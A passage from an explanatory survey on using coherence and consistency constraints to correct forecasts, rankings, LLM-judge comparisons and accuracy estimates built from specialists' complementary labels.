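When the researchers corrected each student's stock forecasts separately, the shortcut algorithm was almost as accurate as the exact calculation, with a Brier score of 0.273 against 0.272. Pooling all 1,598 stock forecasts took about ten seconds, while Osherson and Vardi's earlier method took several hours.

### Intelligence analysts

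An experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts can separate the effect of coherence from that of averaging. The analysts read about a fictional region with four tribes and a detained man who belonged to one of them. They learned how large each tribe was, how common 12 characteristics were in each, and which of these the man had. They then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' theorem, treating the characteristics as independent within each tribe, and got 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent.

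The analysts' four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent. On average they added up to 154 per cent in one half of the group and 177 per cent in the other half, which had just learned an official technique for weighing competing hypotheses. When the researchers asked only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities added up to about 100 per cent. So the analysts could follow the rule with two options, but tended to assign too much probability to each option when there were four.

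The analysts' average absolute error was 0.23, or 23 percentage points. Moving each analyst's figures to the nearest set that added up to 1 reduced this to 0.15, a fall of 35 per cent. Averaging the corrected figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, a total fall of 61 per cent. Averaging alone could not have done as well, because the averages of the uncorrected figures would still have added up to about 1.65, an average error of at least 0.16 per tribe. The excess was a systematic error that most of the analysts shared, and the constraint could remove it because it showed up in the total.

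Much of this improvement had nothing to do with what the analysts knew, however. When the researchers replaced the analysts with random numbers between 0 and 1, the same correction reduced the error from 0.33 to 0.21, about the same percentage reduction as for the analysts. Giving every tribe 25 per cent would have produced an error of 0.135, slightly better than the typical analyst after correction. Only the average across analysts clearly beat it. Averaging more analysts also brought the ranking of the four tribes closer to the correct one, which did not happen with random numbers. The constraint fixed the overall level of the probabilities, but the information about which tribe was more likely had to come from the analysts.

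The researchers also tried dividing each probability by the analyst's total, so that all four shrank in proportion. This gave an error of 0.13, slightly lower than the 0.15 from the nearest-point method. The experiment used only one set of correct answers, so it can't show which method is better in general.

### Giving coherent judges more weight

If incoherence is a sign that a judge is confused or guessing, an analyst could also give incoherent judges less weight. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, tested this idea on data from six earlier experiments. They measured a judge's incoherence, ι, as the distance between the original probabilities and the nearest coherent ones. One of their rules then gives the judge a weight of

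e^(−βι),

where β controls how severely the rule punishes incoherence. With β = 0, everyone counts equally. The forecaster who gave 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain has an ι of √0.02, or 0.14. With β = 10, this forecaster gets about a quarter of the weight of a coherent one.

Two of the experiments used general knowledge. On each of 60 topics, 58 students rated statements such as "Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon", "Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon" and "it was one of the two". In the other four experiments, 2,858 people received statistics about two fictional species of turtle and estimated others that followed from them. Weighting judges by coherence instead of equally reduced the average absolute error by up to 21.4 per cent on general knowledge and 38.0 per cent on the turtles. Collins and colleagues had already made every judge's figures coherent, so this gain was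 in addition to the gain from that correction. Both percentages are the best results from many combinations of weighting rule, severity and group size, so an analyst who has to choose a combination in advance may gain less.

Collins and colleagues think the method works for different reasons in the two tasks. In the turtle task, the laws of probability determine the answer, so a person who applies them properly is both coherent and right. In the general knowledge task, coherence suggests that a person knows the answer. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give the three statements probabilities of 1, 0 and 1 without thinking about the laws of probability.

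Incoherence was a more useful clue to who knew the answer when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. People who were guessing had usually forgotten their earlier figures and contradicted themselves. When the statements came one after another, people could make the figures add up without knowing anything about the moon landing. A supervisor who wants to use this clue should therefore spread related questions out, even though this makes the raw answers less coherent.

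A judge's coherence on some questions was a much weaker guide to their accuracy on others. On general knowledge, weighting judges by their coherence on the other 59 topics brought little or no improvement. It helped more on the turtles, where the same skill is useful for every estimate. In the experiment with intelligence analysts, weighting by coherence did slightly worse than equal weighting.

Coherent beliefs can still be false. A forecaster who gives 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain is coherent, but has a squared error of 1.62 if the day is dry. The incoherent forecaster who gives 0.7 and 0.5 has an error of 0.74 on the same day. The projection guarantee compares a judge's forecasts with a corrected version of the same forecasts, so it gives no reason to trust one judge over another.

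Collins and colleagues ran into this problem in the turtle data. Four participants answered 0.5 to every question, which happened to be coherent, though their average error was about 0.25. Under the most severe weighting, groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25 in one version of the task, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these participants and give them a lot of influence. An analyst can find and remove people who give the same answer throughout, but someone who is certain that Aldrin was first is harder to deal with, because their answers are as coherent as an expert's.

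### Whether to correct or average first

An analyst with probabilities from several incoherent judges can correct each judge's probabilities and then average them, or average first and then correct the result. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, asks when the two orders give the same answer. In one example, two influenza experts judge whether there will be a pandemic in a certain year. Amira gives 0.5 to a pandemic and 0.1 to no pandemic, while Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6.

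With least-squares correction, Amira's figures become 0.7 and 0.3 and Benito's become 0.3 and 0.7, which average 0.5 and 0.5. Averaging before correcting gives the same result, because the averages of 0.35 and 0.35 are also corrected to 0.5 and 0.5. But if the analyst instead scales the figures proportionally, the order matters. Amira's probability of a pandemic becomes 0.83 and Benito's 0.25, which average 0.54, whereas averaging first still gives 0.5.

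Pettigrew proves that least-squares correction and the ordinary average give the same result whichever is applied first. The same is true of proportional scaling and the geometric average, which multiplies the judges' figures together and takes a root. If the two orders give different results and there is no good reason to prefer one order, Pettigrew argues, the analyst cannot justify acting on either result. This is a reason to choose a matching pair of methods. Pettigrew also considers whether the cause of the incoherence could determine the order, for example if a judge never noticed that the questions were connected, but finds this argument weak.

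The proof assumes that exactly one of the events will happen and that the correction doesn't push any probability below zero. For other sets of events, even the matching pair can give different results. In the example of Alice, Bob and Chris, averaging first gives 0.18 for wind and 0.18 for rain and wind together. Correcting first changes only Chris's judgments, making both of these figures 0.30, and the averages are then 0.20 and 0.17. The results differ because Alice rated wind as likelier than rain and wind together. Averaging first lets this gap offset part of Chris's contradiction, which leaves less to correct.

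Which order is more accurate depends on the weather. If there is wind without rain, correcting first gives a squared error 0.033 lower. In all other weather, averaging first is better, but by less than 0.001. The coherent approximation principle amounts to averaging first. It can also handle judges who answered different questions, which neither two-step procedure can do without a further rule.

For events that overlap, Pettigrew prefers least squares with the ordinary average. If the judges are already coherent, this method gives the same answer however the analyst sets up the calculation. With the geometric average, the answer can depend on the setup. For two coherent experts, the chance of a pandemic in either of two years is 0.743 if the analyst pools the separate years first and 0.728 if the analyst pools all the forecasts together.

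### Measuring incoherence

Hess and Levine turn the distance to the nearest coherent set into a general measure of incoherence. For forecasts q, it is

L*(q) = min Σ ℓ(pᵢ, qᵢ),

where the minimum is over all coherent sets p, and ℓ is a penalty for changing one forecast from qᵢ to pᵢ. If ℓ is the squared change, the forecasts of 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain have an incoherence of 0.02, which is also how much their squared error fell.

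The connection holds for all *proper scoring rules*, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. Hess and Levine draw on a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues, which shows that each such rule has a matching ℓ and that moving to the nearest coherent set under that ℓ improves the score by at least L*, whatever happens. The logarithmic rule, for example, penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what occurred. With its matching ℓ, the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.604 and 0.396, and the penalty falls by 0.043 whether or not it rains. An analyst can therefore calculate the minimum improvement before anyone knows the outcome.

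The choice of ℓ may not matter much in practice. Hess and Levine tried to guess a hidden letter in five-letter English words by combining two sets of probabilities, one based on the letters before the gap and one on the letters after it. They guessed correctly about 34 per cent of the time using the ℓ that matches the logarithmic rule, and about 33 per cent of the time using the same function with its two arguments swapped.

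They also propose using the measure on language models. A model can produce a false statement, perhaps because the prompt contained one, even though its internal activity may carry information about the truth. In 2022 Burns and colleagues suggested extracting this information with a *probe*, a small program that takes the internal activity for a statement as its input and returns a probability that the statement is true. They trained the probe without any human labels, by minimising

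(q₁ + q₂ − 1)² + min(q₁, q₂)²,

where q₁ is the probability for a statement and q₂ the probability for its negation. Hess and Levine show that the first term is a case of their measure of incoherence. The second term is there to stop the probe from returning 0.5 for everything, the same answer that misled the weighting rule in the turtle data.

Hess and Levine suggest training several probes together on different layers of the model, using several wordings of each statement and statements linked by other logical relations as well as negation. If the incoherence stayed high, the model might have no consistent belief about the matter, or the probes might have picked up the wrong features. They have not tested these ideas on a language model.

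Swapping q₁ and q₂ leaves the original formula unchanged, so a probe that rates every true statement false and every false one true does as well as a correct probe. Comparing related statements, such as a conjunction and one of its parts, could distinguish the two probes. If it is raining but not windy, the inverted probe assigns probability 0 to "it is raining" and 1 to "it is raining and windy", which is incoherent.

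## Rankings and tournament results

When probability forecasts contradict each other, an analyst can resolve the contradiction by adjusting several of them slightly, for example by lowering one from 0.7 to 0.6. Judgments about tournament results or rankings can't be adjusted this way, because a tennis player either wins a match or loses it. If these judgments contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the analyst has to work out which.

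### An eight-player knockout

Eight players enter a knockout tournament with a known bracket, so the first-round pairings are fixed, as is the path each player would take to the final. Afterwards, eight spectators each report how many matches a different player won, from 0 to 3. There are 4⁸, or 65,536, possible combinations of reports. But the tournament has only seven matches, each with two possible winners, so only 2⁷, or 128, of those combinations (one in 512) can be correct.

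Suppose A wins the tournament, beating B, C and then E in the final. A has three wins, E has two, C and G have one each, and the others have none. Each of the seven matches produces one win, so the eight players' win counts must add up to seven. A single wrong report changes the total, so the analyst always detects it.

Correcting the error is harder because the rules don't determine which report is wrong. If E's spectator reports three wins, the total is eight and both finalists appear to have won the final. Lowering either A's or E's figure to two gives a possible result.

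Other errors are easier to trace. If B's spectator reports one win, the total is again eight, but A and B met in the first round, so one of them must have no wins. Changing B's figure to zero is the only single correction that gives a possible result. Each of the eight reports can be wrong in three ways, which makes 24 possible single errors, and the analyst can correct ten of them. The other 14 give a player the same number of wins as one of their opponents, so either figure could be wrong.

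The general principle comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. Let *d* be the smallest number of reports that must change to turn one possible result into another. The analyst can then use the tournament's rules to detect errors in up to *d* − 1 reports, but can be sure of correcting them only if fewer than *d*/2 reports are wrong. Here *d* is 2, because swapping the finalists' figures gives another possible result. The analyst can therefore detect any single error but may not be able to correct it, and may miss two errors.

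The analyst's ability to detect errors also depends on the question. If seven spectators each reported on a different match, saying whether the player from the upper part of the draw won, all 128 sets of answers would be possible results, and the analyst could never detect a mistake. Asking for each player's number of wins can reveal errors because the answers are partly redundant. When two corrections remain possible, as with the finalists, even a vague memory of who won the tournament helps the analyst choose between them.

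### Transitivity

An ordering is *transitive*, meaning that if Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Chloe, Ana is taller than Chloe. This constraint excludes a larger share of the possible sets of pairwise comparisons as the list grows. With five people, 12 per cent of those sets match an order, but with ten people only one in 9.7 million does.

But whether transitivity exposes a mistake depends on which comparison is wrong. Suppose a judge compares every pair in a group by height and gets exactly one comparison wrong.

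| Distance between the two people in the true order | Cycles of three people | What the analyst learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next to each other | None | Nothing, since the answers form another possible order |
| Two places apart | One | One of three comparisons is wrong |
| Three or more places apart | Two or more | Which comparison is wrong |

A wrong comparison of two people's heights forms a cycle with each person whose height is between theirs. If there are several such people, the wrong comparison is the only one that all the cycles share, so big mistakes are the easiest to find. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to clean up comparisons made by language models, removing those that conflict with the best overall order.

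Counting cycles takes only each item's number of wins, *wᵢ*. Among *n* items, the number of cyclic triples is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term counts all triples, and the sum counts those in which one item beats the other two. If a judge answers at random, a quarter of triples are cyclic on average. The statisticians Kendall and Smith divided T by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1 to get a *coefficient of consistency*.

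A judge can have a perfect coefficient and still be unreliable. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* that a judge who invents a random order and answers every comparison from it would score 1. They tested three language models on ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama had the highest consistency, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

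### Recovering an order from noisy comparisons

With many comparisons, several will usually be wrong. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, studied how much of the true order an analyst can still recover. In their model, a judge compares every pair of *n* items once and cannot repeat a comparison to get a fresh answer. Errors are independent, and each answer is right with probability at least ½ + γ, for some fixed γ > 0.

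The analyst looks for the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. If each comparison is right with the same probability *p*, and an order contradicts *k* of the *N* comparisons, the probability of getting exactly these answers from that order is

pᴺ⁻ᵏ(1 − p)ᵏ.

Since *p* is above one half, this is largest when *k* is smallest, so the order with the fewest contradictions is the most likely.

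Braverman and Mossel proved that, with probability approaching 1 as the list grows, every such order is close to the true one. The items' distances from their true positions add up to at most a constant times *n*, and no single item is off by more than a constant times log *n*. The average displacement therefore stays bounded however long the list is. This is possible because each new item is compared with all the others. The exact order of a long list can't be recovered, because only one noisy answer directly compares each pair of neighbours.

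The main idea of the proof is that a wrong order can fit as well as the true one only if the judge got at least half of the comparisons on which they differ wrong. If they differ on *D* comparisons, the probability of this is at most e^(−2Dγ²). For a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time, γ is 0.1, and the bound is 14 per cent for 100 differences but about two in a billion for 1,000. The probability shrinks quickly enough as *D* grows to outweigh the large number of wrong orders.

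But the constants can be very large. At γ = 0.1, the condition in the proof limits the average displacement only to about 1,300 places, which is no help with a list of 100 answers. The theorem describes how error grows with list length, so an analyst with a short list would have to measure accuracy in a trial.

Computing the best order can also be slow. For arbitrary answers the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Random errors make it easier, because adding one item to a well-ordered list moves the others only slightly. Braverman and Mossel use this in an algorithm whose running time is a power of *n*, but the exponent can grow in proportion to 1/γ⁴. One version needs only on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons instead of all the pairs. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) gives a faster method whose bound on the largest displacement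 is only slightly weaker.

Independence matters more than speed for human judgments. The proof can be extended to related errors, as long as each judgment is still more likely to be right than wrong by the same margin, regardless of the other judgments. A shared bias breaks this condition. If a judge always prefers the longer of two answers, the judge will be wrong whenever the incorrect answer is longer, and the resulting ranking by length will contain no cycles.

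A fixed margin γ is also unrealistic for close pairs. In *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged which of two candidates had the higher value of a scientific property. It did little better than chance when the values were close, and was right about 65 per cent of the time when they were furthest apart. Such a judge will misorder candidates with nearly equal values. That often matters little, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this case.

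### Adding a scale of strength

An order only describes who ranks above whom. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which developers often use to turn comparisons of AI answers into training scores, also gives each item a strength θ. The probability that item *i* beats item *j* is

e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

The model assumes more than transitivity. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, the model requires A to beat C 84 per cent of the time. A rate of 75 per cent would be consistent with the ranking A, B, C, but not with the model.

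The assumption amounts to a balance equation. The logarithm of the odds that A beats B is θ_A − θ_B, so the three log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A must add up to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the model fits exactly if and only if this sum is zero around every cycle. Nobody knows in advance that this equation is true, whereas a set of accounts is known to balance.

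Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each. Every possible ranking contradicts at least one of these results, and three rankings contradict exactly one, so the ordering constraint doesn't determine which of those three to choose. The Bradley–Terry model gives the players equal strength, which is reasonable if the cycle arose by chance. But if each player really beats the next 70 per cent of the time, the model will still predict 50 per cent for every match, however many results are collected.

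The two approaches can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose each pair plays 100 matches. A beats B 51 times and C 55 times, and B beats C 95 times. The order with the fewest contradictions puts A first, because A won most of its matches against each opponent. When every pair plays equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks players by total wins, so it puts B first, with 144 wins to A's 106. The fitted strengths are therefore an unreliable guide to who would win a match between A and B.

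### Cycles that are not mistakes

A cycle in height comparisons always contains an error, but preferences, like match results, can form a cycle without any mistake. Imagine a judge who picks whichever answer is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

The judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and has applied the rule correctly each time. If the rows are three voters instead, each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulated populations with random shares of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6 per cent of these populations had cyclic majorities.

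In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for the cause of cycles in seven language models' comparisons. Each model repeatedly compared 50 items in pairs on four tasks: the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, the funniness of jokes, and whom a runaway car should hit. In nearly all cases, the contradictions were too large for a single ranking plus independent noise to explain, even with the wording and the order of presentation held fixed.

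A mixture of several orders often predicted the answers better than a single order. Human answers to the car dilemmas also split into several orders. One, with a weight of 59 per cent, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26 per cent, favoured doctors and executives. Forcing a single order on these answers would hide a real disagreement. But the researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a mixture of orders from related errors.

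On the factual tasks, the mixtures reflected confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B usually ranked Denver 41st of the 50 cities but sometimes ranked it third. Comparisons involving Denver therefore tend to be wrong together, a kind of dependence that Braverman and Mossel's theorem does not allow. If the model had always ranked Denver third, no cycles would have revealed the mistake.

### What enforcing an order did to accuracy

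Developers now often use language models instead of people to compare answers. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 4.0 per cent of instructions when the three models it was judging clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5 per cent when they were similar. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21 to 23 per cent in both cases. The order of the answers in the prompt affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons on more than 96 per cent of instructions.

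A model can judge consistently on average but very inconsistently on particular documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models judge summaries of 30 documents written by eight summarization systems. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples were cyclic, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For one model on one document, 30 per cent of triples were cyclic, more than random answers would give on average.

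Gupta and Kumar then replaced each judge's comparisons with the ranking that contradicted the fewest of them, and compared that ranking with human rankings of the eight systems. Agreement was higher than with win counts for one judge, lower for another and the same for two. Each change was equivalent to one pair of systems moving into or out of the human order. The judge with the most cycles had almost no agreement with people before the repair, and none of the repair methods improved it.

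In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small judge model on a larger model's comparisons, once on all of them and once without the roughly one-fifth that conflicted with a consistent order. Removing those comparisons reduced the share of answers involved in contradictions from 64.3 to 50.5 per cent, but agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent.

Liu and colleagues removed suspect comparisons and used the rest to train a model to write better answers. Its score on a test of difficult requests rose from 51.6 to 52.9, a gain about as large as the typical variation between training runs. When they reversed the suspect comparisons instead of removing them, the score fell to 51.0. They take this as a sign that these comparisons were mostly uncertain rather than backwards.

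Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, discarded whole sets of comparisons that contained many cycles. GPT-5 compared the answers of 20 models to 80 questions and to several rewordings of each. Discarding the most cyclic sets reduced the average ranking error from 0.068 to 0.056, where 0 means the ranking is identical to a public leaderboard and 1 means it is reversed. Discarding these sets helped in five of eight subject areas.

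Choosing the judge with the fewest cycles can mean choosing a less accurate one. Liu and colleagues tried several instructions for the same judge. The most accurate instruction gave 85.7 per cent correct comparisons and cycles in 6.7 per cent of cases. The most consistent one gave cycles in only 2.3 per cent of cases, but only 76.8 per cent of comparisons were correct. That instruction led the judge to declare more ties, which left fewer comparisons that could contradict one another.

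Gupta and Kumar recommend using cycles to find documents that a person should check, instead of trying to repair the ranking automatically. However, this may not direct scarce experts to the most important mistakes. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that most violations of transitivity came from comparing answers of nearly equal quality, where a wrong choice does little harm.

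## Specialists who can only rule answers out

Giving rankings or probabilities is demanding for a judge. A judge who can only reject one option on a multiple-choice question may still be useful, because exactly one of the options is correct. Yin and colleagues use this constraint to measure an AI system's accuracy on questions that no single person can answer. A judgment that rules out one option, such as a cardiologist's "not a heart disease", is called a complementary label. With four possible answers, one such label leaves three, so it rarely shows whether the system got the question right, but many labels together can show how often the system is right.

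### Estimating accuracy from exclusions

In Yin and colleagues' protocol, each question has K options, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the evaluator picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. A yes gives an *ordinary label*, which states the correct answer, and a no gives a complementary label. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (2017) had suggested asking online workers the same kind of yes-or-no question, to save them from searching through a long list of classes.

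Let A be the system's accuracy, and let q be the share of complementary labels for which the system's answer avoids the excluded option. A correct answer always avoids it. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and since the evaluator chose the specialist at random, each of these is equally likely to be the excluded one. A wrong answer therefore hits the excluded option with probability 1/(K − 1), so

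1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q = 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The exclusions exposed a mistake on 10 per cent of the questions, and they expose only a third of all mistakes, so the system must be wrong about 30 per cent of the time. The evaluator still doesn't know which answers contain the unexposed mistakes. In a small sample, the estimate can be negative, as it would be if q were 0.6, which gives −0.2.

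### The price of a weaker label

With *n* complementary labels, the variance of the estimate is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/*n*. With *n* ordinary labels it is A(1 − A)/*n*. To match the precision of *n* ordinary labels, the evaluator therefore needs

(1 + (K − 2)/A) *n*

complementary ones. For four options and an accuracy of 80 per cent, that is 3.5 times as many. A hundred ordinary labels give a standard error of 4 percentage points, a hundred complementary labels give 7.5, and it takes 350 to get back to 4. For 16 options and an accuracy of 20 per cent, the evaluator needs 71 times as many.

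These ratios overstate the number of specialist answers the protocol needs, because on average one answer in K is a yes and provides an ordinary label. Yin and colleagues estimate the accuracy separately from each type of label and then take a weighted average. The ordinary estimate gets the weight

w = V_c / (V_o + V_c),

where V_o and V_c are the variances of the ordinary and complementary estimates. Both depend on the unknown accuracy, so the evaluator plugs in a first estimate of it. They also derive a maximum-likelihood version, which looks for the accuracy that makes both sets of results most probable. It gives nearly the same answers.

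For example, 400 questions with four options yield about 100 ordinary and 300 complementary labels. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is 4.0 points from the ordinary labels, 4.3 from the complementary ones and 2.9 from the mixture. An evaluator would need 186 ordinary labels to match the mixture's precision, so about 2.2 specialist answers are as informative as one ordinary label. With 16 options, the figure is about 13 rather than 71.

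When there are many options, it can be better to ask several specialists about the same question. With 16 options, asking specialists in random order until one says yes or only one option remains takes 8.4 answers on average and produces an ordinary label. With four options it takes 2.25, so asking several specialists has no advantage. In *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*, Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2019) similarly found that classifiers trained better when all the exclusions for an example were treated as a set than when they were split into separate labels.

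### Experiments with labels made from answer keys

Yin and colleagues generated the complementary labels in their experiments from known answers, because collecting them from specialists on tasks beyond any single expert would have cost too much. The experiments therefore test the estimators and how noisy they are, but not whether specialists can reliably rule answers out.

Small OpenAI models answered the questions in four standard tests. The researchers estimated the models' accuracy from 300 labels of each type (120 for GPQA) and compared these estimates with the accuracy on the full test. The table gives the average estimates over three runs in per cent, with the typical standard error in brackets.

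| Test and number of options | Ordinary labels | Same number of complementary labels | Mixture | Full test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro, many subjects (10) | 78.3 (2.4) | 77.0 (8.0) | 78.0 (1.8) | 78.0 |
| MedQA, medical licensing questions (4) | 92.9 (1.5) | 92.7 (2.7) | 91.9 (1.1) | 92.7 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (4) | 64.2 (4.4) | 59.2 (9.4) | 65.1 (3.3) | 59.5 |
| MATH, with step-by-step reasoning (5) | 84.9 (2.1) | 80.4 (5.0) | 83.9 (1.6) | 83.9 |

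The mixture has the smallest standard errors, partly because it used more labels, adding K − 1 complementary labels for each ordinary one. Its estimates differed from the full-test accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels alone. Both averages include a second run of MATH without step-by-step reasoning. On GPQA, the mixture's error was larger than that of ordinary labels alone.

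The answer options in these tests don't correspond to fields of expertise, so Yin and colleagues added two datasets in which they do. In the first, a model had to identify which of 16 industries a company belonged to from its Japanese financial report, and was right only about a fifth of the time. With 496 reports, the standard error was 7.1 points with the ordinary labels alone and 6.5 with the mixture, so adding 15 exclusions for every ordinary label hardly helped. In the second, a model sorted medical abstracts by type of disease with an accuracy of about 70 per cent, and the mixture reduced the standard error from 0.96 to 0.73.

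The researchers also used exclusions as a training signal. ADAS and AFlow are search programs in which a language model designs workflows for answering questions, tests them and tries to improve on the best. Both normally score each workflow against known answers. When they used exclusions instead, both found workflows that beat seven hand-designed ones on GPQA, mathematics and medical abstracts. The paper doesn't compare these with workflows found using ordinary labels, so we can't tell how much performance was lost by using the weaker signal.

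Yin and colleagues tried both q and the corrected accuracy as the score, and report whichever did better. With ADAS, q gave 47.2 per cent on GPQA and the corrected accuracy gave 42.4, but on medical abstracts q gave 61.6 and the corrected accuracy gave 67.8. They attribute the drop on GPQA to the correction amplifying noise. This explanation isn't convincing on its own, because the correction amplifies real differences between workflows by the same factor, and both scores rank any set of results in the same order. The gaps may come from how the search programs use the size of the scores, or from chance.

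### Specialists who make mistakes

The formula assumes that specialists are always right about their own field. Suppose they fail to recognise 10 per cent of the cases that belong to it. With four options, about 3 per cent of the complementary labels will then exclude the correct answer. If these mistakes are unrelated to the system's own, a system that is 80 per cent accurate will appear to be 73 per cent accurate. This error is systematic, so collecting more labels won't remove it.

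Specialists may also claim cases outside their field. *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003) describes an experiment in which 32 board-certified physicians from four branches of internal medicine each worked through four cases. They proposed more diagnoses within their own specialty than outside it, and considered those diagnoses more probable. Answering a yes-or-no question about one's field is easier than diagnosis, but the same tendency could produce false yeses.

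False yeses make many ordinary labels wrong because most cases a specialist sees under this protocol are outside their field. If specialists wrongly say yes to 10 per cent of those cases, 23 per cent of the ordinary labels will be wrong when there are four options, and 60 per cent when there are 16.

The constraint provides a partial check. Exactly one option is correct and the evaluator picks specialists at random, so about one answer in K should be a yes. With four options, false claims at this rate would raise the share of yeses from 25 to 32.5 per cent. The evaluator can notice this increase without knowing any of the answers. But missed cases lower the share, so the two kinds of mistake can cancel out.

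*CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people exclude the right answer, though it tested online workers rather than specialists. The workers saw a photo and four randomly chosen classes, and picked one that didn't apply. Across four datasets, between 2.8 and 5.2 per cent of their labels wrongly excluded the correct class. On ten classes of photos, the best training method reached 64 per cent accuracy with error-free, randomly generated exclusions, 38 per cent with the workers' labels, and 83 per cent with ordinary labels. Removing the wrong exclusions closed most of the gap between the workers' labels and the generated ones.

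*CAVA* (Mai, Lin and Nguyen, 2026) measured how quickly wrong exclusions degrade training. On ten classes of photos, accuracy was 68.5 per cent when 2 per cent of the exclusions were wrong, 38.7 per cent when 5 per cent were wrong, and 7.9 per cent when 10 per cent were wrong. With ten classes, exclusions that are wrong 10 per cent of the time are no better than random.

Their remedy uses 2,000 photos with trusted labels to find exclusions that probably name the correct class. Removing these exclusions brought accuracy above 81 per cent at all three error rates. Because a wrong exclusion names the correct class, the researchers could also reuse the exclusions they found as ordinary labels. On the human labels from *CLImage*, accuracy rose from 42 per cent to 80 per cent with removal and to 86 per cent with reuse.

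These figures are optimistic, because the method compared photos using features learned from the correct labels of the training photos, which a developer in this situation wouldn't have. A test with features learned without those labels still gave 88 per cent, even though a quarter of the exclusions were wrong. Training directly on the 2,000 trusted labels gave 72 per cent. The exclusions therefore helped, but the method still needs someone who can supply correct answers.

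### Choosing which specialist to ask

Hospitals normally send a patient to whichever specialist seems most relevant, but the accuracy formula requires the specialist to be chosen at random. Suppose a system is right 70 per cent of the time on questions with four options. If specialists always ruled out the wrong answer the system was most likely to choose, they could expose every mistake. Then q would be 0.7, and the formula would give an accuracy of 10 per cent. If they ruled out only absurd options that the system never chooses, q would be 1 and the estimate would be 100 per cent.

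People who can choose what to exclude don't choose evenly. The workers in *CLImage* favoured excluding "airplane" and "automobile" overall, but tended to exclude animals when the photo showed a vehicle. If the evaluator chooses the option at random, this habit can't affect the result.

If random assignment isn't possible, the evaluator needs to know how uneven the choice was. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) describes a way to estimate this from a small set of trusted examples and correct for it in training. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) describes a method that lets some classes be excluded more often than others, as long as the examples excluded from each class are a random sample of those outside it. An evaluator could apply the same idea when measuring accuracy. If the cardiologist answers twice as many questions as the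 rheumatologist, each mistake the cardiologist's exclusions expose should count half as much.

Choosing unevenly which classes to rule out can even help in training. With 100 classes, a random exclusion leaves 99 possibilities, and standard methods reach an accuracy of about 6 per cent. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) grouped similar-looking images and had a vision-language model choose every exclusion within a group from the same four classes. The exclusions then gave information about which group an image belonged to, and accuracy rose to 46 per cent. With 200 classes, it rose from 4 to 32 per cent. A developer who assigned specialists this way for training would still need a separate set of randomly assigned questions to use Yin and colleagues' formula.

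### Overlapping fields and missing options

Some cases belong to more than one field. If a thyroid disorder causes a heart problem, the cardiologist and the endocrinologist may both say "yes", or each may say "no" and leave it to the other. Yin and colleagues suggest that methods for multiple complementary labels could help with overlapping fields. These methods suit a specialist whose "no" rules out several options, but they don't determine which field a borderline case belongs to.

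The list of options must also include the correct answer. If it doesn't, every specialist will rightly say no, and with four options the system's answer will differ from the excluded option three times out of four. The formula then gives an accuracy of 25 per cent on these questions, although every answer is wrong.

Open-ended questions have no list of possible answers, but Yin and colleagues think that some can be turned into multiple-choice ones. When a large piece of software fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault lies in theirs. This works if the fault is in a single component, but if it comes from how two components interact, both teams may truthfully say that theirs works correctly.

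## Probabilistic programs that combine rules with a model of the judges

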